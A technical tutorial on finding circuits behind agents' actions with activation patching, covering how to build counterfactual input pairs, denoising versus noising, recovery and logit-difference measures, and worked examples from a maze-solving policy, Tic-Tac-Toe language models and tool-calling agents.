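# Finding the circuit behind an agent's action with counterfactual input pairs and activation patching

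## What activation patching is and what it measures in an agent

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its internal values, called activations. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, overwrites the matching values with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the overwritten values carried something that the output depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts this approach with black-box methods, which study only how outputs vary with inputs. Researchers developed activation patching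 mainly on language models that predict the next word, but it works the same way on agents, whose outputs are actions.

Suppose an agent in a maze comes to a junction and turns left, towards a piece of cheese. It may have turned because of the cheese's position, a dead end on the right, or a general tendency to turn left that it learned in training. Watching the agent in more mazes can narrow down the possible causes, but won't show where in the network the decision happens.

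*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a real agent much like this one. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of a maze and either steps in one of four directions or stays still. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. A step towards the top right therefore has at least two possible causes, the cheese and the corner, which are hard to tell apart from behaviour in ordinary mazes.

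### The network and its parts

A policy network takes an agent's observations and outputs a score, called an action logit, for each available action. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The routing solvers in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) are policies of this kind. They build a route one stop at a time, scoring the unvisited stops at each step. Other policies don't choose from a list of actions. The robot policies that Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) tested in *STAGE* output a continuous movement command with seven components.

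Many recent agents are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer divides its input into positions, which in an agent might be words of an instruction, patches of a camera image, squares of a chessboard or past moments of an episode. Each position has a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each position it can read from and bringing in a weighted mix of information from their streams. The MLP works on each position separately. The stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's heads and MLP. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits. GPT-2 small, a language model studied in much of this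 research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

Each component adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can replace one term without editing the others. Convolutional agents such as the maze network have image-shaped grids of activations instead of residual streams, and recurrent agents carry a memory vector from step to step. A researcher can overwrite these too.

Researchers usually use activation patching to find a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. At the junction, a circuit might consist of one head that locates the cheese, an MLP that computes which branch leads there, and a later head that carries the result to the position where the network outputs its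 action. Anyone who proposes this circuit is claiming that these components and connections produce the left turn, and that most of the network could be doing something else without affecting it.

### Reading a fact and using it

Training a probe is one way to look for a circuit, but a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some fact, such as which side the cheese is on.

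*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can read a value that has no effect on the output. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k, and a third holds k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer comes entirely from the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but patching that unit doesn't change the answer. On the input 1, 2, 3, the first unit holds 3. If we replace that with 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, the network still answers 6.

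Trained agents may contain the same mismatch. Jin and colleagues kept a robot's camera view and physical state fixed and changed only which object the instruction referred to. In one set of these tests, linear probes on the activations of OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, gave a sensitivity of 1.000 for the requested object, against 0.094 for the action. The probes could fully decode the target, but the movement barely responded to it. Jin and colleagues treat the probes as evidence of what a classifier can decode and make no claim about what the action decoder relies on. Finding that out requires changing the activations and observing the action. Their preliminary patching had only a limited effect, and the internal mechanism remains unresolved.

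### The three runs

The standard experiment, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes two inputs and three runs. For the maze agent, take two pictures of the same junction, identical except that the cheese lies down the left branch in one and down the right branch in the other. The agent turns left in the first, the clean input, and right in the second, the corrupted input. ("Corrupted" is only a convention here. The second maze is a perfectly ordinary one.)

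1. In the clean run, the network processes the clean input and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the corrupted input and the researcher records the action logits.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, except that at one chosen component the researcher substitutes the activation saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes with the substituted value.

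The researcher then repeats the patched run for every component of interest. The researcher can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests something different.

Each run is scored by its logit difference, which is the logit of one action minus the logit of its rival, here left minus right. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities, so 0 means an even choice and +4 means left is about 55 times as probable as right. An advantage of this measure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is that a component that raises both answers' logits equally has no effect on it. In the maze, a component that favours moving over standing still would raise the logits for left and right together, and the subtraction would cancel its effect.

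Raw logit differences are hard to compare between one pair of inputs and another, so researchers usually rescale them by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. When the researcher patches a single attention head, the difference becomes +2. The recovery is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75, so this head's clean activation restores three quarters of the gap. The patch also changes the agent's decision, and it now prefers left over right in a maze where the cheese is on the right.

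A recovery of 0 means the swap left the score at its corrupted-run value, and 1 means it restored the full clean-run score. Patching the residual streams at all positions of a given layer together must give exactly 1, because they normally contain everything the later layers receive. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug.

Recovery can also fall outside this range. If the patched difference were −5, recovery would be −0.125, meaning that the clean activation had pushed the agent further towards the right. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the score of the correct answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Patching in the clean activation of such a head makes the clean action less likely. If the patched difference were +5, recovery would be 1.125. This can happen when the patch includes components that favour left but omits others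 that oppose it in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a researcher who has found half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones may appear to have recovered everything.

Recoveries for different components need not add up to 1. If an early head feeds a later one and most of the decision runs through both, each may score 0.75 on its own. The formula also divides by the difference in the agent's preference between the clean and corrupted inputs, so when that gap is small, a trivial shift can look like a large recovery. The gap is therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

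### What the pair cancels

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. If an activation has the same value in both runs, patching it leaves the corrupted run unchanged, so the recovery is exactly 0. In the maze pair, this holds for any component that depends only on the walls, the junction or the agent's position. Only components whose activations vary with the side the cheese is on can score above 0.

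Counterfactual pairs let the researcher choose what to vary, which is their main advantage over ablation, the older practice of setting activations to zero. Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, so the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the choice between left and right. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the use of pairs with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates where a model stores the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates how it handles the landmark. Changing only the second input changes which part of the computation patching finds. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a pair that differs by a single letter, "The manager" and "The managers", which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are".

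This cancellation makes a recovery of 0 ambiguous. The component may do nothing for the decision, or it may do something that both mazes require equally. For example, the agent must recognise a junction to turn at one, but the components that recognise it will score 0 on this pair. High scores can also mislead. If the wall colour changes along with the cheese, some high-scoring components may be tracking colour, and you can't tell from the scores alone. Even with a well-matched pair, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions, a successful patch does not prove that the component is the only cause, and a failed one does not prove it irrelevant, since redundant circuits may exist.

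### Where the method came from

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in an influential form in 2001, separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, the drug also affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. They kept the prompt "The nurse said that", gave one component the value it would have had if the prompt had begun "The man", and measured how far the model's preference between "he" and "she" moved. They also noted that researchers can run the same network with and without a change, whereas doctors can't observe the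 same patient both with and without a drug. Geiger and colleagues used what they call interchange interventions to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. If some location in an adding network holds the sum of the first two numbers, then moving its value from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 must produce 12. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later made such swaps part of a general theory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how a model recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They made their corrupted run by adding random noise to the subject's name instead of writing a second prompt. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single middle-layer state at the end of the name brought back 8.7 of them. In the same year,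 Wang and colleagues went from single components to a whole circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That task is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Because of this history, activation patching has several names. "Interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" can all refer to it or to a close variant, though "causal tracing" sometimes means only the version with random noise.

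Researchers have since applied activation patching to agents. Askari and colleagues replaced a routing solver's representation of its starting point with that of a stop it had already visited, then tracked how the rest of the route changed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the same clean, corrupted and patched runs for robot policies. It also notes that every combination of layer and position needs its own forward pass, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

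## Choosing the decision and building the pair of inputs

Because the swaps detect only what differs between two inputs, much of the work in a patching experiment happens before anyone looks inside the network. With an agent, it starts with choosing a moment in an episode. For the maze agent, the procedure goes like this:

1. Find a decision point, a step at which a small change in the input would change the action. In a maze, that means a junction.
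2. Name the variable to isolate, such as which branch the cheese is in. Writing it down first makes it easier to notice when an edit has changed something else.
3. Make the smallest edit that changes this variable. Move the cheese, and leave the walls, the colours and the agent's position alone.
4. Run the agent on both inputs. Confirm that its action flips and that the logit difference is well away from zero each time.
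5. Check that the edited input is legal and that it resembles what the agent met in training.
6. Match the two inputs in length and position, so that each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.
7. Build many such pairs and hold some out. Use one set to look for important components and the rest to test whatever turns up.

### Most steps leave nothing to decide

In most parts of a maze, such as corridors, an agent heading for the cheese and an agent heading for the top-right corner take the same action. Moving the cheese doesn't change the action there, so there is no decision to trace by swapping activations.

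In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues define a decision square as the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. Their mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares, and the point of divergence is unambiguous. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The researchers generated 10,000 mazes, discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese already in the top-right region, and kept 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

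They then looked for the part of the network that encodes the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly preserves the layout of the image. They moved the cheese around a fixed maze and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them (numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), the activations shifted with the cheese.

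The channels follow the cheese, but this is only a correlation, as with a successful probe, so the researchers then swapped the channels' activations between mazes. The donor was a different maze with different walls, and its cheese was either in the same place as the recipient's or somewhere else. The same-place donor keeps only the cheese's location fixed, unlike a minimal pair, which changes only one variable. If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a same-place donor should not change the agent's choice. Across 200 mazes, swaps changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else that has a small effect.

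Mini and colleagues also measured the effect over every open square in 30 mazes, where it nearly disappeared. Swaps from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, and same-place swaps changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. These results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier measurement, which counts changes in the top action rather than averaging shifts in probability. The researchers also point out that many tiny changes can produce the same average over the whole maze as a few large ones at the squares that matter.

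Editing the channels by hand redirected the agent. The researchers changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, setting channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid cell matching a target square. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route to the target, averaged over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. The researchers chose +5.5 by tuning it on a single maze rather than recording it from a real input. I would therefore rely more on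 the swaps between mazes to learn what the agent ordinarily does, and use the edit to learn how far these channels can steer it.

### Checking the edited input

An edit can obey the rules of the environment and still produce an input unlike any in training. In most of the mazes above, the cheese is outside the region where it appeared during training, because the researchers wanted to know how the agent generalises. To explain the agent's ordinary behaviour, you would need pairs with both cheese positions inside that region.

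An agent can behave normally on an unfamiliar input, so its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the input is familiar. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe from a description of the board, then gave them boards that no sequence of legal play can reach. The models replied with ordinary legal moves, as they did on real positions. Yet probes on the activations separated reachable from unreachable boards perfectly at every layer, though partly through simple differences in the number of pieces. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn as a grid of text characters instead of described in words, so both inputs in a pair should use the format in which the agent performs well.

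The two inputs should have the same number of tokens because a swap copies activations from a position in one run to the same position in the other. If the edit adds a token to an instruction, every later token shifts by one position, and the swap puts one token's activations where another's belong. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods that locate circuits and variables in language models, avoids this by using names that are a single token in every model it tests. For a tool-using agent, changing one verb in the request can also keep the lengths equal.

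Images can be misaligned even though they always have the same size. Suppose the cheese is on the left in the clean maze and on the right in the corrupted one. If the researcher copies only the grid cells around the left-hand position, the corrupted run gains a signal for cheese on the left and keeps its signal for cheese on the right, so the later layers receive something like a maze with two pieces of cheese. Copying the whole channel avoids this.

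Holding out pairs at random may not be enough. A Tic-Tac-Toe position has up to eight rotated and mirrored versions. When Nagar and Tan divided positions at random between training and testing, every one of the 549 test positions had a rotated or mirrored version in the training set. They therefore made a second split that keeps all versions of a position together. Pairs for patching need to be split the same way, with all the pairs from a particular maze on the same side. Mueller and colleagues go further in one of the benchmark's tasks, where the private test set uses names and objects that never occur in the public data.

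Testing on held-out pairs can reverse a finding as well as weaken it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that found connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of a task and negative in others. The team resampled its data repeatedly and dropped the connections whose sign wasn't stable. The held-out pairs should also vary more than the pairs used for searching. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow edits for exploring, because they help identify what each component tracks. They recommend wide variation for confirming, so that every variable in the proposed circuit changes.

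### Noise, matched swaps and removal

A researcher can corrupt an input by adding random noise, swapping in a matched alternative or removing information. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched swaps, keeping the rest of each experiment the same. For noise, they added random values to the vectors representing the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors. For matched swaps, they replaced the key words with similar ones of equal length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

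One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last word of the subject. With noise, recovery had a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there, but with matched swaps the peak barely stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the result, though, since matched swaps gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

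A second experiment, on 500 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, suggests why the methods disagree. Attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. On clean sentences, their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.58. A matched swap changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the correct answer, and the heads switched to attending to "John" in the same way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda also restored the clean values of the heads that direct the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 after the matched swap and 0.49 after noise. It seems that noise erased the information about who was giving and also disrupted later heads, so restoring the right heads no longer fully repaired the answer. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence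 tentative.

The results also depend on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if it is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments on factual recall, the model can still give the correct answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore. Noise also doesn't supply a second answer to compare with the first. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" makes Rome the correct answer, but scrambling "Eiffel Tower" doesn't make any particular city correct, so the researcher has to choose a second answer separately to compute a logit difference.

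Another way to remove information is to replace an activation inside the network with zero or with its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main objection, that both zeros and averages may be too far from any activations the network actually produces. The alternative is to remove the information from the input, for example by deleting the cheese from the maze. Every activation is then one the network actually computes. But an empty maze is unfamiliar to the agent, because its training episodes ended when it reached the cheese.

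Moving the cheese from left to right isolates which branch to take, whereas deleting it isolates whether there is anything to pursue besides the corner. Mini and colleagues used the second kind of pair, taking the difference between the activations with and without cheese at the start of a maze. Subtracting that difference throughout the maze made the agent much less likely to choose the path to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to choose that path. The subtraction often produced the same behaviour as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the difference encodes whether cheese is visible at a given place rather than a general drive to seek it.

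A matched swap is the best default for most purposes. Zhang and Nanda recommend it whenever possible, with noise as a fallback when no suitable alternative of the same length exists.

### The second input helps to define the circuit

Even among matched swaps, the choice of swap affects what the experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the correct answer "John", which changes both the name and its place in the sentence. If the corrupted prompt instead begins "Mary and John" and has Mary giving the milk, the answer is again "John" but is still the second name mentioned, so the experiment traces the name and not its place. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" leaves no repeated name, which removes the pattern that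 made "Mary" the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice had a large effect, even with the same model and original sentences. Their swaps missed most of the three name-mover heads when they altered the second mention of the giver. When they instead altered the first mention and the other name, almost every version of the method found all three.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In their example, replacing a name in the sentence with a random one changes the task to choosing the correct name over a random name, rather than simply producing the correct name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual for every example, so that two methods can't reach different circuits merely because their users chose different pairs. For an agent, "the circuit for turning left" is an incomplete description, because the circuit for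 turning left instead of right may share few components with the circuit for turning left instead of standing still.

The benchmark's results show how closely a circuit can depend on the replacement values used to find it. One fast search method, applied to the names task in GPT-2 small, produced circuits that came within 0.03 of the full model's behaviour when it used counterfactual inputs, and within 0.29 when it used dataset averages (0 would be a perfect match). Mueller and colleagues say this result is expected, because they evaluated all the circuits by inserting counterfactual activations. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check directly whether a method picked out the right connections. On that model, averages scored higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.73 for counterfactuals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is one search method and one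 artificial model, so I wouldn't conclude that averages are better, but a circuit's good score is weaker evidence than it appears when the test uses the same kind of pair that produced the circuit.

### One hundred pairs of Tic-Tac-Toe boards

Nagar and Tan built pairs that follow most of the procedure closely. The two boards in each pair differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces, and the same player is to move on both. Each board has exactly one best move, which they computed by searching the game to its end, and the best move is different on each board. Moving a piece is a better edit than adding one because it keeps the number of pieces the same and so doesn't affect whose turn it is.

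They made 100 such pairs and ran a 28-layer model on one board from each pair, the recipient. At a chosen layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, they replaced the recipient's residual stream with the one from the other board, the donor. Everything else in the run still came from the recipient.

Without a swap, the model played the recipient's best move on 72 pairs and the donor's on 10. With a swap at layer 25, it played the donor's best move on 66. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 left its behaviour unchanged. When the researchers used a random, unrelated board as the donor at layer 25 as a further control, the corresponding count was 12.

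A high count isn't surprising for a swap as late as layer 25. After the last layer, the model computes its next output only from the stream at the answer position, so a swap close enough to the end must transfer the donor's answer, however the model arrived at it. If the model plays the donor boards about as well as the recipient boards, even a perfect transfer would produce the donor's best move on only about 72 pairs, so 66 is close to the maximum.

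The failures at earlier layers are more informative. At layer 21, replacing everything at the answer position didn't change the model's move. The later layers must have brought in the information that determined the move from other positions, where the recipient's board was intact. The information that separates the two boards therefore becomes decisive at the answer position somewhere after layer 21, and it's largely in place by layer 25.

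Nagar and Tan describe this as locating the decision in the late layers, which is a stronger claim than the swaps support. An earlier layer might select the move at another position, such as the words describing the board, and a late attention head might then copy it to the answer position. Swaps at the answer position alone can't rule that out. They also don't show which heads or MLPs determine the move, or whether the model represents threats, lines or something cruder. The paper's pseudocode swaps only selected features, but the reported experiment replaces the entire stream at the answer position, so it can't separate the move from anything else stored there. A natural next step would be to swap the stream at the words describing the moved piece, layer by layer, and then swap individual heads between layers 21 and 25.

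The unrelated-donor control is a good check because any large disturbance might change an answer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching in unrelated states for this reason. However, the paper that ran the control describes the result in two ways. According to the main text, the unrelated donor moved the prediction in only 12 of 100 cases. According to the appendix, it transferred its own board's move in only 12. The appendix version would be odd if the stream at layer 25 simply held the chosen move, because an unrelated board's move should then transfer about as readily as a paired board's. The final layers may still compare the incoming state with the recipient's board, so that the transfer works only when the boards nearly agree. The control makes generic disruption an unlikely explanation for the 66, but it doesn't establish what the stream contains.

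### How pairs go wrong

An edit often changes two things when the researcher meant to change one. Moving the cheese from the left branch to the right usually also changes how far away it is, and Mini and colleagues found that distance affects whether this agent reaches the cheese. They could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were larger. A left-right pair that also moves the cheese farther away therefore mixes the effects of direction and distance. A mirror-image placement can equalise the first two distances but usually not the third. It may be easier to balance the set of pairs, so that the cheese moves closer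 to the corner in half of them and farther from it in the other half.

The Tic-Tac-Toe pairs have a subtler version of this problem. Moving a piece empties one square and fills another, so the boards differ in which moves are legal as well as in what the opponent threatens. In some pairs, the moved piece may land on the square that was the best move on the other board. The best move then changes only because the old one is no longer legal, and a component that only detects occupied squares could look like part of the model's strategy. Requiring both best moves to be legal on both boards would exclude these cases. In robot experiments, an instruction can vary in several ways at once, so researchers can build separate pairs for each variable.

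Another fault is an edit that changes only the agent's confidence. Suppose the cheese moves from two steps down the left branch to ten steps down the same branch, and the logit difference between left and right falls from +4 to +1. The agent turns left both times. The recovery formula still has a gap of 3 to divide by, so the scores look normal. But the high-scoring components are likely to be those that register how near the cheese is, not those that determine which way to turn. Checking that the top action differs between the two inputs catches this fault.

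A flip isn't enough either. If the logit difference goes from +0.1 to −0.1, the top action changes, but the gap is too small for the recoveries to mean much. The fourth step therefore requires both a flip and a sizeable gap.

Applying that step strictly also acts as a filter, which creates a problem. Researchers have good reason to discard pairs the model gets wrong, since it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. When testing whether a model uses a particular variable, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where it answers either the original or a counterfactual input incorrectly. Arad and colleagues restrict their comparison to combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy.

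The pairs that survive, however, may not be typical. In the maze, they will tend to have the cheese nearby, because the agent often doesn't go to distant cheese. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the best model that Nagar and Tan trained chose a best move on 83.1% of unfinished boards with at most two legal moves, but random legal play would score 76.0% on those boards. With five or more legal moves, the model scored 63.6% and random play 39.2%. If the model's success on one board of a pair were independent of its success on the other, requiring both answers to be right would keep about 69% of the pairs with few legal moves and 40% of those with many. The filtered set would therefore favor positions where the model beats random play by the least, and a circuit built from it might describe a shortcut.

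One study of a chess network dealt with easy cases by using a weaker model to help choose the edits. An easier precaution is to report how many pairs each filter removed and to compare the remaining pairs with the discarded ones on measures such as distance to the cheese or number of legal moves.

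## Running the swaps: which activations, which direction, which measure

Once the pairs are ready, a researcher has to choose which activations to copy. A transformer has thousands of places to patch, and most of them have no effect on the agent's decision. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces of the network and then moving to smaller ones.

The largest useful piece to patch is usually the residual stream at one layer and one position. Patching each layer and position in turn produces a map of scores. A high score shows that the information has reached that position by that layer, but not which layer put it there.

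The next step is to patch the output of each attention layer and each MLP. This output contains only what the layer adds to the residual stream, so patching it separates the layers that add the information from those that merely pass it on. Later patches can target single attention heads, single neurons, or the channels of a convolutional network such as the maze agent.

The smallest pieces to patch are learned features, which are directions in the activations that a second network is trained to find. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) took prompts that a language model answered in text and patched in activations from matching prompts on which it called a tool. Patching the whole output of one late MLP made the model call the tool on 41.0% of the prompts. Patching one learned feature of that MLP did so on 37.0%, compared with 6.5% for a control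 feature, so a single feature accounts for most of the MLP's effect.

Starting with large pieces can miss components that matter, because a large swap measures only the net effect. If one head in a layer has a recovery of +0.3 and another has −0.3, patching the layer's whole attention output may show no effect. A sweep over single heads often takes little enough compute to run on every layer, including those that looked unimportant.

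### Counting the forward passes

A sweep over *k* components and *n* pairs takes *n* × *k* patched runs, plus a clean and a corrupted run for each pair. For example, the chess network in Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, with 24 heads and 1,024 MLP neurons per layer. Its positions are the 64 squares of the board.

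| What to patch | Patched runs per pair | For 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, by layer and square | 15 × 64 = 960 | 96,000 |
| Attention and MLP outputs, by layer and square | 2 × 15 × 64 = 1,920 | 192,000 |
| Single heads, all squares at once | 15 × 24 = 360 | 36,000 |
| Single heads, by square | 360 × 64 = 23,040 | 2,304,000 |
| Single neurons, by square | 15 × 1,024 × 64 = 983,040 | 98,304,000 |

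The coarse sweeps are practical for a network this small. Jenner and colleagues patched the residual stream on about 22,500 puzzles, for a total of 21.6 million patched runs, and report that each of their experiments took at most a few hours on a fast GPU.

Sweeps take many more runs on large models and long inputs. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 70-billion-parameter language model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Agents often have much longer inputs. The multi-turn transcripts that Gong and colleagues used run from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens. With 10,000 tokens and 36 layers, even the coarsest sweep takes 360,000 runs per pair.

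A researcher can save runs by patching a whole block at once, such as the tool descriptions or the user's request, and subdividing only the blocks that have an effect. Gradient-based approximations also save runs, because they estimate every component's effect from a few passes. A third option is to test only a few positions chosen in advance. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can either answer a multiple-choice question or pay to consult an expert. The study scanned 8 layers at 3 positions using 128 questions, fixed one layer at each of two positions, and then tested those choices on 512 other questions. New questions were needed because the best of the 24 noisy scores from the scan tends to overstate the true effect.

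### Denoising and noising

Most of the swaps described so far copy clean activations into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

An invented agent at the maze junction has two heads, A and B, that each output 1 when the cheese is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. A later MLP, C, reads both and sets the logit difference, left minus right, to either +4 or −4. In one version of the agent, C produces +4 if at least one head outputs 1, and in the other, only if both do. The two versions behave identically in every maze, because the heads always agree unless someone intervenes.

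| Run | Logit difference if either head suffices | Logit difference if both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no swap | +4 | +4 |
| Corrupted, no swap | −4 | −4 |
| Denoise A (A = 1, B = 0) | +4 | −4 |
| Noise A (A = 0, B = 1) | +4 | −4 |
| Denoise C | +4 | +4 |
| Noise C | −4 | −4 |

If either head suffices, denoising A or B alone restores the left turn completely. Noising only A changes nothing, because B still outputs 1, so a researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that neither matters. If both heads are needed, noising either one breaks the left turn, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

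Heimersheim and Nanda, who make this argument with logic gates, describe denoising as testing whether activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as testing whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither property implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result that, without further assumptions, the effect of patching a component does not limit the effect of deleting it from the weights, or vice versa. The effect of patching depends on how much the component's value differs between donor and recipient, while the effect of deletion depends only on its value in the recipient.

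Real components often fall between the two versions of the toy agent. If C added the heads' contributions, making the logit difference 4A + 4B − 4, denoising A and noising A would both give 0, halfway between the clean and corrupted scores. A difference between the denoising and noising scores is therefore a clue to how components combine.

Whether a swap counts as denoising or noising also depends on which behaviour is under study. Copying activations from the cheese-left maze into the cheese-right maze is denoising in a study of left turns and noising in a study of right turns. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that denoising a pair in both directions therefore covers noising as well. The toy agent turns right only when neither of two heads outputs 1, so both heads are needed for turning right, while either is enough for turning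 left.

Neither denoising nor noising proves a circuit by itself. Denoising C restores everything even though C can't locate cheese, because C's clean output already reflects the clean outputs of A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda call what denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit. A component that passes the noising test does belong to the circuit, but the test can miss interchangeable components, and some networks have backups that compensate when a component fails. Noising also doesn't show that the components it finds are enough to produce the action.

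Running the swap in both directions catches at least the most obvious errors. You et al. counted a result only if the forward and reverse swaps each shifted the decision significantly in the predicted direction. Of 36 comparisons, 18 met this criterion.

### Choosing a measure

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most of the common measures. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that stream. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference in one run will therefore tend to add about 2 in another.

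The same change in logit difference can change probability by very different amounts. For an agent with two actions, raising the left-minus-right logit difference by 2 adds 10 percentage points to the probability of turning left if the difference starts at −4, 46 points if it starts at −1, and 1.5 points if it starts at +4. Measured by probability, effects therefore look larger when the agent starts near an even choice.

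Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure changes where a computation appears to happen. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they added up the effects of patching MLPs at the subject's last token (such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower") and divided the total by the total for the subject's middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. The swaps were the same in both cases, but only the first ratio strongly suggests that the last token is special.

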